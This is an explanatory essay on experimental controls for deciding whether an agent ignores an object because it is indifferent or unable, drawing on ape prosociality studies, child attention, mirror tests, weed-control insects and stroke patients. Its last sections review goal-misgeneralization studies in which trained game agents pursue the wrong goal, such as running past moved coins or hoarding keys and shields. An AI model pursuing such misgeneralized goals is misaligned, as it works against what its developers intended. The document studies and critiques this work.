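The 0.1s allow for accidental contact. Now suppose the agent fails to reach the cube when it is alone but reaches it when it needs to. For each hypothesis, we multiply the chance of that failure by the chance of that success. Indifference gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, inability gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the other two get 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 each. Bayes' rule then gives

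$$P(\text{indifferent}) = \frac{0.855}{0.855 + 0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.0475} \approx 0.82$$

Inability stands at about 9%. Before the needed-object test, with only the failure alone to go on, indifference and inability were level at about 47% each. The same method covers the other possible results:

| Cube alone | Cube needed | Prefers the rival | Indifferent | Unable | Able only without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
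| Reached | Reached | 47% | 5% | 1% | 47% |
| Reached | Not reached | 25% | 3% | 47% | 25% |
| Not reached | Reached | 5% | 82% | 9% | 5% |
| Not reached | Not reached | under 1% | 5% | 94% | under 1% |

"Prefers the rival" and "able only without a rival" get the same probability in every row. They make the same predictions whenever the rival is absent, so no number of tests without the rival can distinguish them. The first explanation is about the agent's goals, while the second is about a limit on what it can perceive or do. Some patients with a similar limit can detect an object by itself but not when another competes for their attention.

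The experimenter can separate a preference for the rival object, the ball, from an inability to cope with a rival by making the gate transparent, so that the ball stays in view. Suppose an agent that can reach the cube with a rival present does so in this version with probability 0.95, and any other agent does so with probability 0.1. If the agent reaches the cube both alone and in this test, the probability that it prefers the rival rises to about 82%, and the probability that it can't cope with a rival falls to about 9%.

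The answers are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the cube lies close to the route to the gate, an agent that can't see it might touch it half the time. Raising the probability of that touch from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of indifference from 82% to 61% and raises the probability of inability from 9% to 32%.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses a more elaborate form of this reasoning to estimate several abilities at once. It examines tests of whether agents in a virtual environment understand that hidden objects still exist, which include basic control tasks that measure the agents' other abilities. The experimenters tried the method on synthetic agents with known strengths and weaknesses, because real agents with specified levels of each ability would be extremely difficult to create. Some of these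 synthetic agents understood hidden objects but had one serious weakness elsewhere, and others behaved as if they understood hidden objects when they did not.

### What the tests take for granted

The calculation considers only four hypotheses, and many more would fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this. They were interested in working out what humans want from what humans do, but the mathematics applies to other agents too. They split behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of an agent's skill and all of its biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation:

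$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. An agent that always takes the shortest path to the ball may be an excellent planner that wants the ball, or a planner that wants to avoid the ball but always chooses the worst action. Watching the agent in more environments does not rule out the second explanation. Nor does a preference for simple explanations, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost no complexity.

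The needed-object test also relies on assumptions. If an agent fetches the cube to open a gate and otherwise ignores it, the agent could still want cubes but lose the ability to reach them whenever there is no gate to open. We reject this explanation because we assume that an agent's skill at reaching a cube doesn't depend on why it is going there. We also assume that an agent that has always gone to balls is pursuing them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some such assumption is unavoidable if behaviour is the only evidence. If experimenters can also look inside the network and find that its internal response to the cube is the same with and without the gate, a loss of ability becomes less plausible.

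Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is unclear what counts as wanting something. For example, it is unclear whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants it only tomorrow, or only with olives. This is a serious problem for giving each system a single score, but less of a problem for comparing tests. If an agent reaches the cube on 95 out of 100 levels when the cube opens a gate, and on five out of 100 when it doesn't, people who disagree about what "want" means can still agree that inability doesn't explain most of the neglect.

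### Designing a fair control

An agent may lose track of the cube only when the ball is present, so the ball should be visible in the control too. The control should also match the original test in distance and obstacles. Ideally, the cube sits where the agent ignored it, and the two levels differ only in whether a gate blocks the way to the ball.

An object's position can affect an agent's performance a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mouse agents on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Some agents did well with the cheese in certain squares and badly with it in others.

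Experimenters should run the control on the same network that ignored the object, with learning switched off. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that some of their test mazes cannot be solved, and use agents trained entirely on mazes with moved cheese to estimate the highest score anyone could expect. This is a sensible way to check the mazes and shows what a network of this design can learn. But those agents had different training, so their success is not a control for a network that runs to the corner.

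Researchers need to set the pass mark before they see the results, and it should be high enough that inability can't explain most of the neglect. Suppose an agent ignores the cube on 90 of 100 levels and reaches it on 95 of the 100 matching levels where it needs to. Inability can then explain at most five of the 90 cases. If it reaches the cube on only 40 of the matching levels, inability could explain as many as 60. A researcher who already believed the agent had the wrong goal might count 40 successes as a pass. Harding and Sharadin guard against a similar temptation by requiring evaluators to register in advance how they will decide whether a model was trying.

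Experimenters should report the result alongside a baseline for how often the agent touches the object by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent that had only seen the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or invisible, so it probably collected coins only by accident.

The needed-object test requires its own baseline, because an agent stuck at a closed gate may wander until it bumps into the cube. If an agent touches an invisible cube on 10% of such levels, it has only about a 1% chance of touching it on six or more levels out of 20. If the baseline is 40%, that chance is about 87%, and six successes would be no evidence that the agent can see the cube.

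## Experiments on animals and patients who ignore an option

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let chimpanzees in Louisiana and Texas choose between two ways of getting a piece of food. Only one way also delivered an identical piece to another chimpanzee. The animals seemed to ignore the difference. Researchers then argued for more than a decade about whether the chimpanzees didn't care about their companions' food or ignored it for some other reason.

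### The 2005 experiment

The chimpanzee that chose, called the actor, got one piece of food either way. The option labeled 1/1 also gave one piece to the recipient, and the option labeled 1/0 gave the recipient nothing.

In Louisiana, seven unrelated adults who had lived together for at least 15 years took turns as actor and recipient. The two faced each other from opposite enclosures, separated by an apparatus with two expandable arms. Each arm had a food tray at either end, and pulling its handle brought one tray within the actor's reach and the other within the recipient's. In Texas, 11 actors with no experience of such tests each had a single partner in the next cage, behind wire mesh. Two clear trays stood one above the other in front of both cages. Pulling a hose swept the food on one tray forward and locked the other tray.

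A chimpanzee might pick 1/1 only because it is attracted to the larger amount of food. Silk and colleagues therefore offered the same choice with the second enclosure empty, as a negative control. A chimpanzee that cares about its companion should choose 1/1 more often when the companion is present.

Having a partner present made almost no difference. In Louisiana, actors chose 1/1 56% of the time when alone and 58% of the time with a partner. In Texas, both figures were 48%. None of the 18 actors chose 1/1 significantly more often with a partner present. The position of the food had a much clearer effect. The odds of choosing 1/1 were 95% higher in Louisiana when it was on the right, and 56% higher in Texas when it was on the upper tray.

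Silk and colleagues also calculated their chance of missing a real effect. If a partner's presence had made actors 15% more likely to choose 1/1, the chance of missing this was 3.5% in Louisiana and 0.2% in Texas. These figures are low partly because each covers a whole group of animals. A 3.5% chance of missing the effect in all seven Louisiana chimpanzees means a chance of about 62% for each one, since $0.62^7 \approx 0.035$. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that was present in only one or two animals.

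The Texas sessions included a positive control for attention. On a fifth of the trials, one tray held food only for the actor and the other held food only for the recipient. When actors responded, they chose their own food 92% of the time alone and 94% with a partner, so they were keeping track of their own food rather than pulling at random. The control did not show that they kept track of anyone else's food.

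Silk and colleagues considered the possibility that the chimpanzees knew how to feed themselves but not that they were feeding their neighbours, and gave several reasons to doubt it. Chimpanzees are good at using devices that they push and pull. The actors had often watched recipients eat after a 1/1 choice, and the Louisiana animals had been recipients themselves. Some recipients begged, which suggests that they had some idea of the actor's role. These observations make ignorance less likely, but they are not a direct test of an actor's understanding.

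### The 2006 objection

The psychologists Richard Beninger and Vernon Quinsey responded in *Nature*, which had also published the experiment. Their *Chimpanzee choice and prosociality* (2006) argued that finding no difference between two conditions doesn't prove that there is none, and that Silk and colleagues needed evidence that chimpanzees do choose differently where we would expect them to. For example, they could test whether an actor chooses 1/1 more often when the recipient is a relative. Silk's group took part in the same exchange and later published further experiments that bear on the objection.

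Beninger and Quinsey were asking for a positive control, and they were right that the experiment lacked the one it most needed. The statistical power calculation doesn't replace that control, because it addresses only the risk that chance hid a real difference. If the actors never looked at the far tray, thousands more trials would have given the same result.

Their example was less convincing, because a positive control needs an outcome that we can predict with some confidence. Chimpanzees in the wild often cooperate with kin, but nobody had shown that they favour kin when pulling trays. If the chimpanzees pulling the trays had ignored their relatives' food as well, we still wouldn't know whether they were indifferent or confused. Bitterman had a similar difficulty with fish and rats, since an effect that is unreliable even in rats is a poor test for fish.

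Later results with relatives were mixed. *The influence of kin relationship and reciprocal context on chimpanzees' other-regarding preferences* reports a kinship experiment that reviewers list among the failures to find food-giving. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, mothers and offspring sat in the same compartment while one of them chose on a screen. They picked the option that fed both on 79% of choices, and five of the six chimpanzees did so more often than chance. Comparing choices with chance is a weaker test than comparing them with choices made when the partner is absent, because an animal that simply likes larger amounts of food would also pick that option more often than chance.

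### Separate actions for each reward

In the 2005 experiment, a single pull delivered both pieces of food, so a chimpanzee focused on its own piece might never have thought about the other. In *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities to deliver food* (2008), Vonk, Brosnan, Silk and colleagues let the same two groups of chimpanzees deliver each reward with a separate action.

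In the Louisiana version, the actor used a light plastic stick to knock capsules of food off the tops of two ramps. One capsule rolled to the actor and the other to the opposite enclosure. The actor had two minutes to dislodge either capsule or both. The seven actors took their own food on every trial but one. They also dislodged the other capsule on 64% of trials when a recipient was waiting for it, and on 70% of trials when the enclosure was empty. Recipients begged on 55% of trials before the actor had sent them anything, but begging didn't increase deliveries. One actor, Candy, delivered significantly less often to recipients that begged.

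The Texas chimpanzees were given the two trays again, but now one tray held only their own food, the other held only the recipient's, and they could pull both. On trials where they pulled at least one tray, they pulled the recipient's 48% of the time with a partner present and 43% without. Only one of the 11, Coco, delivered food significantly more often when a partner was there. Although the 2005 experiment was published first, Coco took part in it after this one and showed no such difference in it.

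These experiments make it much less plausible that the actors were too preoccupied with getting their own food to think about the recipient. The Louisiana actors dislodged their own capsule after an average of 4.5 seconds and the other after 61 seconds, so they had plenty of time after getting their food. They had also learned which capsule they could eat, but that doesn't show they understood what the other capsule meant to the recipient. An actor could distinguish food it can get from food it can't get without connecting the food it can't get with its neighbour.

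Over the course of the Texas experiment, deliveries fell from 73% to 32% of trials with a partner and from 63% to 33% of trials without one. Vonk and colleagues suggest that the actors may at first have hoped to get the food themselves and then learned that they couldn't. This is plausible, but it would mean that the animals hadn't fully understood the apparatus when testing began. Their training had included no trials in which an actor could collect food from the far side.

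### Choosing with coloured tokens

Victoria Horner and colleagues at Emory University thought the machinery was the problem. As The New York Times (2011) reported, they gave seven female chimpanzees tokens to exchange with an experimenter. Each session used 30 tokens, half in a colour that earned food only for the chimpanzee choosing and half in a colour that earned food for her and a partner. All seven preferred the colour that fed both, choosing it up to 66.7% of the time, whether or not the partner was a relative. In control sessions, where only the chooser got food, they had no preference.

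The average in the main sessions was about 59%, according to National Geographic's *Charity of the apes*. This result conflicts with the 2005 experiment less than the headlines might suggest. Compared with an even split, 59% is an odds ratio of

$$\frac{0.59/0.41}{0.5/0.5} \approx 1.44$$

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a partner in the 2005 experiment was 0.77 to 1.59 in Louisiana and 0.87 to 1.43 in Texas. The Louisiana interval therefore includes an effect as large as Horner's, and the Texas interval almost does.

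But the token experiment had its own problems. Horner's team always ran the control sessions after the main ones. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, told The New York Times that this made the results "uninterpretable", because the chimpanzees might have grown tired of the more generous colour. The team also hadn't checked whether the chimpanzees knew what each colour did.

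Amici, Visalberghi and Call (2014), in *Lack of prosociality in great apes, capuchin monkeys and spider monkeys*, repeated the token task with both problems in mind. They tested four species of great ape and one of monkey, in 55 pairings of an actor with a recipient. Half began with the partner present and half with the partner absent. Overall, the partner's presence made no significant difference. But in the pairings that began with the partner present, as in Horner's study, actors chose the generous token 56% of the time, significantly more often than in the control (p = 0.046). Using only that order would therefore have produced a positive result.

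### Letting the subject collect both rewards

Amici and colleagues also tested directly whether the actor understood the tokens. They opened the door between the two rooms so that the actor could go through and eat the recipient's food. An actor that understands the tokens should now choose the generous one, because it gets twice as much food that way. This is a needed-object test, since the experimenters give the actor a reason of its own to attend to the food it had ignored.

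In 45 of the 55 pairings, the actor chose the generous token no more often than chance would predict. Most actors had given no evidence that they knew what the tokens did, so their indifference in the main test reveals little about whether they cared. The informative pairings are the other 10, in which the actor passed this check but still did not favour the generous token when a partner was present.

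Even so, the animals may have understood more than the 45 failures suggest. Amici and colleagues left the open-door test until last so that actors wouldn't come to expect both rewards in the main test. By then, each actor had been through 60 choices in which both tokens earned it the same reward, and it may well have stopped attending to colour.

The same animals, joined by spider monkeys, did much better with sliding platforms. They needed an average of only 3.4 short sessions to learn which platform to pull, including when the food would arrive in the next room and they were free to go and get it. With a partner in that room, no species consistently chose to feed it. Some species even seemed spiteful. Spider monkeys, for example, sent food next door less often when a partner was there than when the room was empty. But the handle that sent food next door was also the one closer to the partner's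 room. When Amici and colleagues angled the handles so that both were equally far from that room, the apparent spite disappeared. The animals had probably been avoiding their neighbours rather than trying to deprive them.

Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, gave bonobos a similar test of understanding before the main test. The bonobos worked a pair of stacked trays like those in Texas. In the first test, each bonobo worked alone and could reach the food at both ends. To pass, it had to choose 1/1 on eight out of 10 consecutive trials. An animal that pulled at random would do this in about 5% of sets of 10, so a pass is fairly good evidence of understanding, although repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

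In the main test, the seven bonobos that passed chose 1/1 on 53% of trials when another bonobo could get the food and on 49% when a clear panel blocked it. The difference was not significant. Five of the seven preferred a particular handle, and Verspeek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made any concern for others harder to detect. Still, all seven knew how to get food to the far end of the tray, and had done so when they could eat it.

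### Children who fail the same game

Burkart and Rueth (2013), in *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, found that young children can pass such a test and then ignore their partner's food without being indifferent. An animal that does the same may not be indifferent either.

The experiment involved 31 pairs of children in Zurich day-care centres. Each pair sat in adjoining playpens, and one child, the donor, could pull one of two stacked trays, each with a dish at each end. The donors were between two and five years old, and the rewards were sweets or salty snacks. Nobody told the children to be generous, and their teachers stayed out of the room.

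Each pair played two versions of the game. In the first, both trays held a reward for the donor and one also held a reward for the other child, as in the chimpanzee experiment. In the second, the only reward was in the other child's dish, so the donor had to make the effort of pulling without getting a reward. During training for the first version, Burkart and Rueth removed the partition between the playpens so that donors could take both rewards, and donors had to learn to choose the tray with two. The children therefore passed a test of understanding similar to the one the bonobos passed.

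When donors had to give something up to be generous, they pulled the generous tray 30 percentage points more often with another child there than with the playpen empty. When they had to give nothing up, the difference was only 7 points and not statistically significant. The children were more generous when it required a sacrifice, which is hard to explain by how much they cared.

Burkart and Rueth looked for the explanation in the video recordings. Donors looked at the other child's dish much more often when their own was empty. When their own dish had food in it, they pulled just as quickly as on trials where nobody else could get anything. In the cost-free version, donors paid no attention to the other child taking the delivered reward in 43.5% of cases, compared with 13% in the costly version. The donor's own food seems to have drawn attention away from the other dish. Attention was an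 auxiliary task demand that the test of understanding did not reveal, because in that test the children could eat from both dishes and so had good reason to look at both.

The same children cared enough about the other child's reward to work for it when their own dish was empty, and in one version they could have been generous without giving anything up. This counts against the explanation that they looked away because they weren't very interested in that reward, although where people look does depend partly on what they care about.

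This explanation probably doesn't account for all the results with apes. Vonk's chimpanzees could eat first and deliver food afterwards, but still made no distinction between a companion and an empty enclosure. Burkart and Rueth's own survey of earlier work includes a 2006 experiment in which chimpanzees had no food of their own to distract them and still showed no concern for a partner. Verspeek and colleagues gave their bonobos a version in which the only possible reward was for someone else. In 350 trials, one adolescent and two juveniles made all eight deliveries, and the adults made none. However, a bonobo had to keep holding the handle while another took the grape, and most of those that pulled let go too soon.

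Silk later helped to test whether the task's design mattered. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, House, Silk and colleagues (2014) let chimpanzees in Texas approach a simple apparatus while they were with their social group. Pulling a single handle tipped two food bins towards the enclosure, one near the actor and one too far for it to reach. When there was no food for themselves, actors pulled on 15% of trials if others could get food and on 5% if there was no food at all. They pulled on 7% of trials when food lay in view beside the far bin but out of everyone's reach, so the sight of food doesn't seem to explain the difference. The 15% figure represents only about 11 pulls in 72 trials. House and colleagues concluded that the complexity of laboratory tasks may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but they did not claim to have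 shown what motivated the chimpanzees.

### The go/no-go experiment

In *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018) defend their 2016 experiment, which had the most thorough controls in this dispute. Chimpanzees sometimes help a companion by removing a peg that holds back its food. The researchers suspected that chimpanzees do this because pegs interest them, especially when another animal is rattling a box nearby, and that the companion's benefit is only a side effect.

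They therefore gave the same action opposite effects in two groups of actors. In the "go" group of six, pulling out a peg unlocked a food box so that a recipient across the corridor could shake food from it. In the "no-go" group of seven, pulling out the peg locked the box. Actors who wanted to help should pull the peg in the go group and leave it alone in the no-go group.

The researchers repeatedly checked what the actors understood by opening a passage to the food box, so that the actors could feed themselves. The stages ran in this order:

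| Stage | Go group pulled the peg | No-go group pulled the peg |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient at the box, first trials | 83% | 86% |
| Actor can reach the box, before training | 25% | 61% |
| Actor can reach the box, after training | 96% | 0% |
| Recipient at the box again | Rarely | Rarely |
| Actor can reach the box again | 100% | 0% |

In the first stage, the two groups behaved alike, and both gradually lost interest in the peg. We can't tell from this whether the actors were indifferent to the recipient, because the second stage shows that they didn't understand the peg even when their own food depended on it. The no-go group pulled it on most trials and locked themselves out.

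Training fixed this for all but two actors, whom the researchers left out of the later stages. The remaining 11 used the peg almost perfectly for themselves, both before and after the second test with a recipient. During that test they hardly touched it, and again the groups did not differ significantly. The actors went straight back to using the peg for their own food afterward, so neither forgetting how it worked nor a general loss of interest in the task can explain why they hardly used it during the test.

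This is strong evidence that ignorance of the mechanism didn't cause the neglect in the second test, but weaker evidence that chimpanzees never help on purpose. Critics asked whether the recipients could signal that they needed help. If chimpanzees help mainly when asked, an actor could understand the peg, be willing to help and still not realise that anyone wanted help. Training also taught the actors to associate the peg with their own meals, so they may have lost interest once it no longer brought them food.

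Another team has found that requests can matter. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review of research on helping, describes a food-delivery experiment by Melis and colleagues in which chimpanzees also removed a peg. They removed it more often when a recipient actively made requests than when the recipient made none or nobody was there. To reduce the appeal of the peg itself, the experimenters had trained the chimpanzees to hold back and had given them other objects to play with. In Vonk's Louisiana experiment, by contrast, begging had made no difference.

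None of these controls tests whether the task can reveal concern for others in subjects that definitely have it, such as human adults. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a review, describes a version of the two-tray game played by people, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Adults made generous choices regardless of their own reward. Seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward, and five-year-olds didn't do so at all. Chimpanzees behaved much like the seven-year-olds. The adults' choices show that the game can detect generosity, but it may also miss it, as the five-year-olds' failure suggests.

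The controls make it hard to maintain that chimpanzees and bonobos ignored their companions' food only because they couldn't work the apparatus, since at least some animals could work it and still showed no preference. The controls haven't established the broader claim in the 2005 paper's title, that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members. For that to be true, chimpanzees would also have to be indifferent when recipients ask for help, and when the goods are ones they compete for less fiercely than food.

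### Marks that an animal can see directly

Mirror experiments have a simpler way to check whether an animal cares about something it ignores. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup put red dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees that were used to mirrors. After waking, they touched the marks much more often when they had a mirror than they had before getting one. The period without a mirror showed how often they touched the marks by accident. Monkeys did not pass the test.

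When Susan Suarez and Gallup tested gorillas in 1981, they put an extra dye mark on the wrist, where the gorillas could see it without a mirror. The gorillas inspected their wrists but not the marks on their faces. They could evidently see the dye, reach it and take an interest in it.

Gorillas often treat a direct stare as a threat, so they may not have looked at the mirror long enough to notice the marks. The wrist mark doesn't control for this failure of perception, because a gorilla can inspect its wrist without looking another gorilla, or its own reflection, in the face.

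The choice of mark matters too. Masanori Kohda and colleagues tested cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish. All 14 fish with a brown throat mark, which looks rather like a parasite, scraped their throats after seeing themselves in a mirror, but fish with blue or green marks didn't. Whether the scraping amounts to self-recognition is still controversial, but a study using only blue and green marks would have missed the scraping altogether.

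### Insects with and without a choice of plant

Before releasing a plant-eating insect to control a weed, entomologists need to know whether it will also attack crops or native plants. In a choice test, they cage the insect with the weed and another plant. In a no-choice test, which is a single-object test, they offer only the other plant.

The two tests tend to err in opposite directions. An insect with its favourite weed in front of it may ignore a plant it would readily eat if the weed ran out. An insect caged with a single plant may accept one it would pass over in the wild, because hunger or a growing load of unlaid eggs makes it less selective. It may even lay eggs on the walls of the cage, so a few eggs on the plant are weak evidence that it chose the plant.

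The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* shows the risk of relying on an animal's preference to predict its behaviour. Government scientists released it in North America in the late 1960s to control musk thistle and its relatives. Earlier tests had shown that it preferred those thistles but could also develop on others. It later spread to native thistles and destroyed much of their seed. Its real preference for musk thistle and its relatives did not guarantee that it would leave other thistles alone where those plants were scarce.

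An insect that rejects the only plant in its cage may dislike the plant, or it may be unable to lay eggs because it is immature, unmated or unwell. Entomologists testing insects for weed control therefore also offer the target weed by itself, either to similar insects or to the same ones afterwards. If the same insects then lay eggs on it, they were probably able to lay before. This positive control checks the insect's condition but not whether it can recognise the rejected plant. For weed control, it hardly matters whether an insect spares a crop because it dislikes it or fails to detect it.

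### Extinction in neurological patients

Doctors often test for damage to one side of the brain by sitting opposite the patient and wiggling a finger on the patient's left, on the right, or on both sides at once. Some patients, most often after a stroke in the right half of the brain, notice the left finger when it moves alone but report only the right one when both move. Neurologists call this *extinction*, because the stimulus on the right seems to extinguish the one on the left. It can also affect touch and hearing.

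A patient who is blind on the left would miss the left finger every time, so the single-finger test separates blindness from extinction. But it can't predict what a patient with extinction will notice when both fingers move, because passing a single-object test only shows that someone can perceive the object when it is alone.

The patient may miss an object on the left when there is another on the right, yet notice it when it is alone. Suppose we put a comb on the patient's left and a cup on the right and asked the patient to pick one up. The patient might take the cup every time, then take the comb once we removed the cup. We might wrongly conclude that the patient had seen both objects all along and preferred the cup. If we swapped the two objects, the patient would take the comb, which would show that the choice depended on position. The children in Zurich behaved in a similar way, though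 for a different reason. They noticed the other child's dish when it held the only reward and neglected it when there was food in their own.

In extinction, a stimulus that the patient doesn't report may still register. In 1979, Bruce Volpe, Joseph LeDoux and Michael Gazzaniga showed patients two pictures or words at once, one on each side. The patients often couldn't name the item on the left, and some denied that anything had been there. Yet they could usually say correctly whether the two items were the same. Information about the left item had reached some parts of the brain and could guide the comparison even when they couldn't name it. So we need to ask whether the information was available for the choice the subject had to make.

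What patients notice also depends on the task. Patrik Vuilleumier and Robert Rafal showed patients with extinction a few shapes spread across both sides of a screen. The patients often missed the shapes on the left when asked where they were, but usually counted all the shapes when asked how many there were.

This complicates needed-object tests, even those that keep the rival in view. If touching a cube opens the gate to a ball, the cube becomes relevant to the task, and an agent may notice it for that reason alone. Its success would show that it can perceive the cube beside the ball, but not that it did so in the original choice test. To find that out, experimenters need to take a measurement during the choice test. Burkart and Rueth recorded where the children looked. Experimenters can also check whether a neural network's internal activity still responds to the ignored object while the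 rival is in view.

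## The first reports of wrong goals in game-playing agents

In 2019, Evan Hubinger suggested training an agent to find a target that always lay in the same part of a maze, and then moving the target. The same year, Matthew Barnett suggested a maze of keys and chests in which keys would be scarce during training and plentiful afterwards. Langosco and colleagues built versions of both, added the CoinRun test, and released their first results in 2021. They called the pursuit of a wrong goal "objective robustness failure" until they adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

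These are still standard examples. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, calls such studies the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". That reading assumes the agents were able to do what they failed to do. Some of the experiments provide good evidence of this, but others provide very little.

### What the CoinRun failure rates measure

Langosco and colleagues trained each CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. They then tested it with the coin in random places and counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, so it reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it reached the end without getting the coin.

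But they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels where the coin had been moved. An agent can succeed on a typical training level just by getting to the end alive, so a low rate of capability failure doesn't show that the agents could find a coin halfway along.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The agents may have learned from those levels to pursue the coin, or to recognise it away from the wall.

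Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied where the coin could appear in training. Agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of each level later collected coins anywhere in the level. So a network of this kind can learn to recognise coins in places where none appeared during training. But unlike the original agents, these agents had trained with coins at various distances from the end wall.

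### The invisible coin

Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as a negative control, to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than this baseline.

The moved coin may have attracted these agents slightly, or it may have disrupted them, since a run in which the agent dies doesn't count as goal misgeneralization. Either way, the agents must have detected the coin for it to affect their moves. But the gap could also come from how the runs were counted, if the baseline includes runs in which the agent died and the other figure excludes them.

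Shah and colleagues found no such gap between visible and invisible coins, averaging over 10 networks and 1,000 runs of each. Both results may be right, because Shah's team used networks with a memory, which Langosco's lacked, and placed the coins by a different rule. If making the coin visible changes nothing, the agent isn't pursuing it, but we don't know whether the agent can see the coin.

### Looking inside the CoinRun networks

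Langosco and colleagues trained networks with two outputs that share image-processing layers. The *actor* picks the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's average estimates on 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even at the end, where it had been throughout training.

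A higher estimate with the coin in view would have shown that the critic detected it. The lack of a difference is harder to interpret. The network may never have learned to recognise coins, because the wall beside them predicted reward well enough, or it may recognise them but assign them no extra value. The actor, which chooses the moves, could also respond to something that doesn't affect the critic's estimate.

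The actor's behavior at the wall didn't match the critic's estimates. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it got that far, so the actor had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall in the run they plotted. These results are good evidence of what the agent does instead of pursuing the coin, but they don't show whether it could have found the coin.

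Langosco's team had also examined coin detection in 2021, using tools that Hilton and colleagues had built to study their own CoinRun network. On ordinary levels, Hilton and colleagues had found one internal feature that clearly responded to coins. On levels with scattered coins, Langosco's team found several, some of which also responded to saws or coloured ground. None seemed to respond to coins regardless of their surroundings. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive. The two analyses also used different sets of pictures, which may have contributed to the difference.

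The team then tested Hilton's network on levels with moved coins, and it ran past them too. That network has an internal signal for coins, so it can detect some of them, but it may recognise them reliably only in their usual surroundings. It is therefore still a serious possibility that, as Langosco and colleagues remarked, an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place.

### More training on moved coins

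Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested several policies on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

| Policy | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| The same, with further training on two possible goals | 65.42% |
| The same, with further training on the coin alone | 71.70% |

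Moving right collects more than half the coins, so a success rate of 59% is much less impressive than it sounds. With this many levels, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points, so the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is real. Armstrong and colleagues think it may come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins. Comparison with the random policy can't rule this out because that policy lacks the skill. A better baseline would be the trained agent with the coin made invisible.

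To train the agent further, the researchers first had it explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. A proprietary algorithm compared pictures from these levels with pictures from the original training and proposed two possible goals, which amounted to getting the coin and getting to the right. A person only had to choose between them. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps, with the algorithm's estimate of success as its reward.

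The agent with further training got the coin on 12.57% more of the levels, or about one in eight, so more coins were obtainable than the original agent collected. In one example, the original agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the other agent goes back and takes it. But the further training may have taught the network to recognise the coin as well as to pursue it.

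The further training took only 0.05% as many time steps as the original training. Shah and colleagues propose a provisional test of capability that allows a little retraining, and by that test the original agent was probably capable of collecting moved coins. The speed of the retraining is also weak evidence that the network could already detect the coins, since learning to detect a new kind of object would probably take longer than learning to approach a familiar one.

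### Agents that can use what they neglect

The evidence of competence is much better in Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In testing, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

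The agent opened other chests during the same tests, so it could evidently recognise a chest, reach it and open it. A positive control would check exactly these abilities, which the agent showed here during ordinary play.

The agent's play doesn't show whether it could tell when it had enough keys. Keys were always in short supply during training, so it never needed to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. An agent that couldn't make this comparison would also collect too many keys. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the picture, and the agent occasionally mistook these for keys it could collect and spent the rest of the run trying to reach them.

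In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for collecting an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. A good player collects shields while monsters remain, then concentrates on apples.

One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on runs of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at roughly the same rate as an agent moving at random, which is about what we would expect from accidental contact.

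The briefly trained agent still collected some apples, though fewer than the others. Its input also marked each kind of object separately, so apples were easy to distinguish. A misplaced preference for shields is therefore a good explanation for its behaviour, and a much better one than an inability to see apples. However, the agent had rarely encountered a grid without monsters, and may not have learned to stop collecting shields when no monsters were present.

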